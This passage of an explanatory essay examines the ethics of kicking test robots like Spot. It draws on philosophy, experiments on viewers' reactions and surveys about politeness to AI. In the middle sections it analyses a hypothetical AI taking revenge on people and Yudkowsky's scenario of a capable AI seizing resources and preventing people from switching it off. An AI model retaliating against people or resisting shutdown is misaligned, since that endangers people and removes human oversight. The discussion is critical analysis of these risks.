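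Another problem with the comparison to attempted murder is that a would-be murderer believes the victim can die, whereas an engineer who kicks Spot knows it can't suffer. Sparrow's argument is strongest against people who enjoy the thought of suffering, as in his examples, and a push test doesn't require such enjoyment. One Hackaday reader compared the tests to shoving an athlete who has asked for it as part of training, and said an angry attack on the same robot would be more upsetting. Raibert's remark that the hockey stick was "the fun part" complicates this a little, but he seems to have enjoyed the showmanship and not the idea of pain.

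Sparrow's conclusion may also be too broad. He holds that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical. It would then be unethical to laugh at two men beating a computer-generated robot with a folding chair, as millions did, or to enjoy much of slapstick comedy.

### Whether moral standing depends on relationships

Coeckelbergh thinks the virtue argument is probably the strongest of the usual ones, but objects that it is entirely about the human. He also distrusts the usual way of deciding whether the robot itself matters. Philosophers first ask which properties give a being moral standing, meaning a claim to moral concern for its own sake, and then check whether the robot has them. If consciousness is the test and Spot isn't conscious, Spot has no standing.

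Coeckelbergh doubts both stages, because people have been confidently wrong before about the moral standing of slaves and animals, and because no one can directly check what another creature experiences. He proposes treating moral standing as a result of how people live with a thing and talk about it, instead of something to establish beforehand. *Towards a social-relational approach* similarly relies on the features people experience when they deal with a robot, instead of certain knowledge of its real features. On this view, the language people use affects a robot's moral standing. Boston Dynamics gave its machine a dog's name, so viewers saw a man kicking Spot rather than testing a quadruped.

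David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, reaches a similar position by drawing on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we have a duty to respond to another being before we know what it is. Gunkel therefore argues that the main question about a robot is how to respond to it, and that deciding what it "is" comes later, if at all.

The obvious objection is that the robot's suffering is fake. Coeckelbergh replies that nobody can be completely certain about the suffering of other people or animals either, and that it may be better to respond with care "just in case the suffering is real". But if caution matters because Spot might suffer, people still need some evidence about how likely that is.

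A theory based on relationships also risks favouring robots just because they are charming. Darling observes that many Americans object to eating horses but not cows, and that support for saving whales rose dramatically once the public heard recordings of their songs. She expects protection for robots to similarly favour the ones people find appealing, but she told Selinger that she was not calling this the best path. Coeckelbergh asks people to be slower and less certain when they decide what counts as a mere thing, though he doesn't say that Boston Dynamics should have stopped kicking Spot.

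### Whether revenge is a reason not to kick

Coeckelbergh opens his paper with viewers' comments about Spot. One reads, "The robot remembers. This is why the robot uprising starts." He lists it as an example of empathy, next to "Poor Spot!", but it is really a prediction. As a piece of advice, it tells people not to kick robots because they may pay for it later. For that to be good advice, four things have to be true:

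1. A later machine has a record of the kick.
2. It takes the kicked robot's side.
3. It wants to punish the person responsible.
4. It has the power to do so.

The robots in the videos lack most of these. Their balancing software does not record who pushed them, and it has no concept of a victim and no goal that punishing somebody would advance. A Hackaday reader similarly wrote of a kicked robot, "It doesn't even know it is being kicked". The robots do have power. A heavy machine with strong motors can injure a person without any intent to do so, as the accidents with Unitree's G1 showed.

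Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a harder case because they learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Another Hackaday reader warned against leaving videos of kicked prototypes for "when the more evolved ones dig it up on the internet". A model could plausibly learn about the kicks, since journalists and viewers have described them online many times. However, they usually call the kicker "a man" or "an engineer", so their accounts would give a model more information about the kicks than about who was responsible.

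It is less clear why such a model would side with Spot. A chatbot and a balance controller have little in common except that people call both machines. But the model's training text includes the revenge joke and many stories in which robots unite against humans, and the model might reproduce that pattern. A third Hackaday reader imagined the videos convincing computers that "people are bad", which would not require any loyalty to Spot. Everyone would then be a target, including people who had always been polite to robots.

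The most disputable part of the revenge scenario is the wish to punish. A language model can write a convincing threat without being angry, just as a playwright can for a villain. Someone who takes the risk seriously can answer that an AI system acting out a grudge would do the same damage whether or not it felt anything. A sceptic can reply that producing vengeful text on request is very different from pursuing one person over an old video, and that developers train these models not to threaten people. Whether a future system would have the power to retaliate depends largely on how much control people give it and whether they can take that control back.

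All four conditions have to hold. If each had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. Not kicking a robot also carries a risk, because a robot that nobody has tested with a shove may fall on someone. This counts against the cautious argument that even a tiny risk of terrible punishment is worth avoiding because not kicking a robot has no downside. A later machine could also approve of the engineers whose tests kept earlier robots from falling. Unless there is some reason to expect a resentful machine rather than a grateful one, the possibility of revenge is not a reason for or against kicking robots.

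### Danger without hatred

Many researchers who worry about dangerous AI do not expect it to resent anybody. In a well-known passage from a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

The reasoning starts with a very capable system that has a badly chosen goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, money or computing power, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. The system may therefore take resources that people need, or stop them from interfering, without having any grudge against them.

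This argument depends on only the last of the four conditions for revenge, power. The system doesn't have to know about Spot, care about Spot or want to punish anyone. People who joke about being remembered as a friend would therefore be in as much danger as the man with the hockey stick, even if they had been kind to robots for years. The G1 that kicked a boy in Urumqi had no ambitions of its own, but the accident shows on a small scale that a machine can hurt someone without hostility.

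If Yudkowsky is right, being gentle with today's robots would do little to prevent the kind of harm he describes. People would instead need to make sure that a powerful system has suitable goals, and that they can still stop it if it doesn't. His argument doesn't prove that an AI system could never behave vengefully, particularly one that had learned from human writing.

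## What experiments and surveys find about viewers' reactions

Researchers can avoid the bias in online comments by recruiting people, showing each of them a randomly assigned clip and asking everyone the same questions. If people who saw a robot being mistreated answer differently from people who saw the same robot left alone, the clips probably caused the difference.

### Whether a kick makes a robot seem to have a mind

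Psychologists had reason to expect that viewers would credit a kicked robot with more of a mind. In what they call the harm-made mind effect, people do this for a robot, or even a corpse, after learning that somebody hurt it on purpose. The usual explanation is that people think of a wrong as involving two minds, one that intends harm and one that suffers it, so when they see deliberate harm, they assume that its target can suffer.

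Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, tested viewers' reactions to Boston Dynamics' own videos. They paid 160 people £1 each to watch one video online and answer questions about it. Two groups saw Spot or Atlas showing off a skill. Two others saw a man mistreat one of these robots, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick, while it tried to do something. A fifth group watched an unharmed Roomba robot vacuum cleaner.

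Participants rated how capable Spot or Atlas was of feeling pain, having experiences such as fear and pleasure, being conscious, and planning and acting. Overall, harm made no significant difference to these ratings (p = 0.65). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 65 times in 100, and the usual threshold for significance is fewer than 5 in 100.

Spot seemed more conscious to viewers when nobody was harming it. Küster and colleagues suggest that this was because the unharmed Spot opened a door, which viewers don't expect from something shaped like a dog. Because the videos differed in what the robot achieved as well as in how people treated it, an impressive trick in one video could have hidden the effect of the mistreatment in the other. The study also had only about 32 people per group, fewer than the 43 the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a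 medium-sized effect reliably.

In one questionnaire item close to the revenge joke, participants rated whether the robot was capable of "remembering events". The researchers combined this rating with those for six other abilities, including communicating and telling right from wrong, into a single agency score, and did not report it separately. The results therefore can't show whether participants thought Spot would remember the man with the stick. Even if they did, they might have expected it to record the event without resentment, as a security camera does.

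Larger experiments with written stories did find that harm makes a robot seem more able to suffer. For *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024), 429 people in one experiment and 677 in another read about a robot called George. In the first experiment, some people read that a Dr Richardson regularly oils George's circuits, while others read that he stabs a scalpel into George's sensors because he envies the robot's creator. Those who read about the stabbing rated George as more capable of feeling pain. The researchers had expected a stronger effect when the story said that George could detect and show emotions, but found no evidence of one.

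Reading about the stabbing had two opposite effects on how much of a mind people saw in George more generally. It raised their ratings of George's pain, and people who thought George could feel pain also tended to credit it with other mental abilities. But after the researchers accounted for the pain ratings, people who had read about the stabbing credited George with less of a mind than people who had read about the oiling. The paper's title refers to both effects, since people seemed to humanise and dehumanise the robot at once.

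Dr Richardson's motive may explain why these results differ from those for Spot and Atlas. Wieringa and colleagues note that unintentional harm does not affect mind perception in the same way as intentional harm. In a push test, the engineer means to push the robot but has an obvious reason other than cruelty. A viewer who understands the test does not see the engineer as a villain, and so has less reason to think of the robot as a victim.

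### Sympathy and anger

People can feel a robot deserves protection without thinking it has much of a mind. Küster and colleagues also measured moral patiency by asking whether the robot deserved compassion, fairness and protection from harm. The mistreated Atlas scored higher than the unharmed Atlas and the mistreated Spot, even though participants generally credited Spot with more of a mind.

The researchers saw this as preliminary support for Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's relational view, in which moral standing need not depend on consciousness. But it supports that view only as a description of how people behave. Viewers might sympathize more with Atlas because it has two arms and two legs, and a critic could call that a mistake.

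Participants were also less outraged than the 2015 press coverage suggested. They rated the man's behaviour from 1 ("definitely wrong") to 7 ("definitely right"). The average was 3.13 for mistreating Atlas and 3.91, almost exactly neutral, for mistreating Spot. The difference between the robots was barely statistically significant, and fell just short of significance when the researchers controlled for participants' gender.

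Researchers in the United States found that viewers were angrier when the people in the videos seemed to be enjoying themselves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 people one of three clips, all about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot, making it fall over repeatedly. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a Unitree humanoid.

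| Average rating | Spider-like robot | Two-legged robot | Unitree humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Viewer's anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Viewer's guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |

The spider-like robot suffered the worst damage but caused the least anger. The researchers attribute this mainly to its less human appearance. However, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also mention in *Whether We Care, How We Reason* that the people in the other two clips laughed at the robots, which could make a viewer angry whatever the robot looked like.

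The 2025 and 2026 papers almost certainly describe the same participants, since both report 201 people with the same average age and numbers of men and women. They therefore count as one study. The 2025 paper calls the Unitree robot a humanoid when describing the method, but "four-legged" and "animal-like" when discussing what viewers wrote. The 2026 paper identifies it as a G1, which is a humanoid.

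Webcam software detected an average of 0.42 brief expressions of anger per viewer for the two-legged robot and close to none for the others. Most viewers therefore showed no such expression, even for the two-legged robot. People may have reported more anger than they showed, or the software may have missed some of it.

Viewers also gave written responses, and their reasoning differed depending on which robot they saw. People who saw the spider-like robot mostly discussed property and whether a machine can feel. "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'," one wrote. People who saw the other two robots talked more about the character of the abusers. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" one asked. This resembles the philosophers' argument that a kick matters because of what it reveals about the kicker. Many of these viewers still said that the robot had no feelings.

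The written answers also conflict with the revenge joke. Several people condemned the abuse because the robot couldn't fight back. One viewer said that the robot "should be able to defend itself", but this was a claim about what it should be allowed to do, not a prediction. Another favoured legal protection once robots have enough processing power, artificial emotions or "stored memories", which suggests that this viewer thought robots didn't have such memories yet.

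A robot that seems to suffer can change what people do as well as what they say. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments in which Marieke Wieringa, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, asked people to shake a robot violently. People felt guiltier if it cried or its eyes grew larger to look sad. Given a choice between shaking the robot and doing a boring task, most had no problem shaking a silent robot but chose the boring task when it made pitiful sounds. Spot and Atlas don't cry when kicked, so viewers can respond only to their stumbling.

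### Unease after watching advanced robots

Küster and colleagues also measured discomfort by asking how strongly people associated robots with words such as "scary", "dangerous" and "aggressive". On a scale from 1 to 9, discomfort averaged 4.64 after the videos of Boston Dynamics' Spot, 4.22 after those of its Atlas and 3.13 after the video of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. All three averages were below the scale's midpoint of 5.

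Videos of Spot and Atlas also made people more hopeful about AI than the Roomba did. On a seven-point scale, hopes such as better health and new forms of transport averaged 5.49 after Spot, 5.31 after Atlas and 4.85 after the Roomba. Overall concern about AI did not differ significantly.

The researchers compared nine hopes and fears separately. People who had watched either Boston Dynamics robot were more worried about AI taking jobs. They also seemed more worried about humans losing control of AI (p = 0.053) and about AI killing people in war (p = 0.057), but both results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With nine comparisons, one or two weak differences could easily occur by chance.

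For this part of the analysis, Küster and colleagues combined videos of mistreated robots with videos of unharmed ones, so these figures don't show that kicking robots makes people fear revenge. People might have become more worried simply because they had seen how capable the robots were, much as viewers joked in 2018 about a SpotMini that opened a door for another robot.

### Judging a robot that fights back

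Corridor Digital's parody existed in two versions, with the same scenes showing either the original actor or the robot that replaced him as the victim. The studio gave both versions to Bartneck and Keijsers, who cut each into 16 short clips for *The morality of abusing a robot* (2020).

The researchers recruited 166 people online and randomly assigned them the human or the robot version. Everyone saw 14 clips of abuse in random order, then two of reactive aggression, in which the victim fights back. The abuse ranged from insults such as "You are completely useless!" to a shooting. After each clip, participants chose one of seven labels for the behaviour: forbidden, unacceptable, frowned upon, discretionary, suggested, called for or required. The researchers scored these from 1 to 7, so a lower score means stronger disapproval.

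People judged the abuse almost equally harshly whether the victim was a human or a robot. Ratings averaged 2.40 for the human and 2.53 for the robot, between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", and the difference was not significant. But people judged the human's retaliation less harshly than the robot's, although the movements were the same. Ratings of the retaliation averaged 3.74 for the human, close to "discretionary" (up to him), and 2.99 for the robot, or "frowned upon".

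Bartneck and Keijsers then checked whether people disapproved more of the robot's retaliation because it seemed more abusive. Participants had also rated each clip's abusiveness on a seven-point scale, and rated the robot's retaliation about one point higher than the human's. When the researchers compared people who had given similar abusiveness ratings, the gap in acceptability shrank from 0.74 points to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. Perceived abusiveness therefore accounts for the gap statistically, but it is only a partial explanation. Calling an act abusive is close to calling it unacceptable, and this result does not explain why the same kick looks more abusive when a robot delivers it.

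The researchers offer three possible reasons. People may believe that a robot deserves protection but has no right to defend itself, as many people believe about animals. They may expect a robot to be more rational than a human and so blame it more for lashing out. Or they may know so many stories about robot uprisings that they find a robot that fights back threatening and sympathize with it less.

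These results count against the idea that viewers who pity a mistreated robot also approve of its revenge, but they don't prove that people who enjoyed the parody were unusual. The participants watched separate clips and answered questions after each one, while a viewer of the full video sees the abuse build to a comic climax. People can also enjoy revenge in a comedy without thinking it acceptable, as they do in many films about humans.

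The researchers excluded 39 participants who had seen the video before or found the clips unrealistic, leaving 127. The excluded participants were less inclined to anthropomorphise. When the researchers included them, abuse of the robot seemed slightly more acceptable to participants than abuse of the human, but the difference was still not significant. The difference in how participants judged retaliation remained. Participants were judging retaliation they had just watched, and the researchers did not ask whether they expected a real robot to retaliate.

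### Whether people expect machines to remember

Researchers do not seem to have asked people directly, in any published study, whether they expect a mistreated robot to remember who hurt it and take revenge. The closest evidence comes from surveys about politeness to chatbots and voice assistants, in which some people give a version of the bargaining joke as their reason for saying "please".

In June 2024, 39 percent of 2,000 Americans thought that "our past behavior" towards AI, Alexa, Siri and robots would one day "be taken into account somehow", according to Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*. People could agree with this without expecting revenge. They might, for example, expect a company to use old conversations to personalise its service. Talker Research did not publish the exact question with its results, and its respondents had opted in to online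 surveys for small rewards, so they may not represent Americans in general.

In the same survey, the most common reason polite users gave was "it's just my way" (68 percent), while 29 percent said that everyone deserves good manners, human or not.

About 12 percent of AI users in the US and the UK say they are polite to AI in case of a robot uprising, according to a December 2024 survey by Future, TechRadar's publisher, of 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that 67 percent of American AI users were polite, and that 18 percent of those polite users gave a possible uprising as their reason. In the UK, 71 percent were polite, and 17 percent of them gave that reason. The result is widely quoted as 12 percent of all people, but only about half of those surveyed used AI, so the figure would be about 6 percent of the whole sample.

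How Future asked the question probably matters even more. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* reports that 55 percent were consistently polite, 12 percent were polite because of the uprising, 20 percent preferred to be direct and 13 percent saw no reason for politeness. These add up to 100, which suggests that people picked one of four answers. If so, polite users could choose only between ordinary good manners and the uprising. Someone who picked the uprising might have been frightened or might just have liked the joke. Tom's Guide calls the fear "tongue-in-cheek".

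Tom's Guide also says that the share fell from 18 percent in the previous poll. Its figures imply that the total share of polite users stayed the same, but TechRadar reports that politeness rose in both countries. Because these accounts conflict, the apparent fall is poor evidence that people had become less worried.

People also have practical reasons to be polite to AI. Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* found in July 2025 that 67 percent of British users always or sometimes used polite language with AI tools. Among all 2,189 adults surveyed, 36 percent thought politeness made a helpful answer more likely. Only 13 percent agreed that AI can feel emotion, while 56 percent agreed that its advance threatens the current structure of society, so at least 43 percent saw AI as a threat to society without agreeing that it can feel emotion. Ipsos did not ask about an uprising or retaliation.

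Estimates of how many people are polite to AI depend on the question's wording. YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, and Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and India were the only ones where more than half regularly said "please" or "thank you". Ipsos also counted people who were polite only sometimes, which makes a high figure more likely.

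Newer surveys include individual answers that sound like the joke about machine revenge, but don't measure how common such answers are. In March 2026, Talker Research surveyed 2,000 American office workers who used AI, and 86 percent said "please" and "thank you" to it. One respondent wanted to "be remembered positively when our robot overlords take over", which Talker Research called "survival humor". Others thought good manners produced better answers, or worried that rudeness to a machine might become a habit.

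Another answer, which seems more serious, comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey in May 2026 of 1,000 American adults who used AI for emotional or social purposes. In written responses published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, one person called ChatGPT a friend, admitted to "some fears" about what AI would do in future and thought it best "to stay on its good side". Another respondent was kind to AI because they believed that robots must have feelings "in some form". A person could have either of these reasons for treating AI well without the other.

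Some children seem to expect a machine to punish rudeness. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), a study of children who had smart speakers at home, some recommended politeness because they feared consequences or punishment from the device. Another child thought a speaker should "swear back" at a rude person. A smart speaker already answers when somebody talks to it, so a rude reply is easier to imagine than a robot taking revenge years after a man kicked it.
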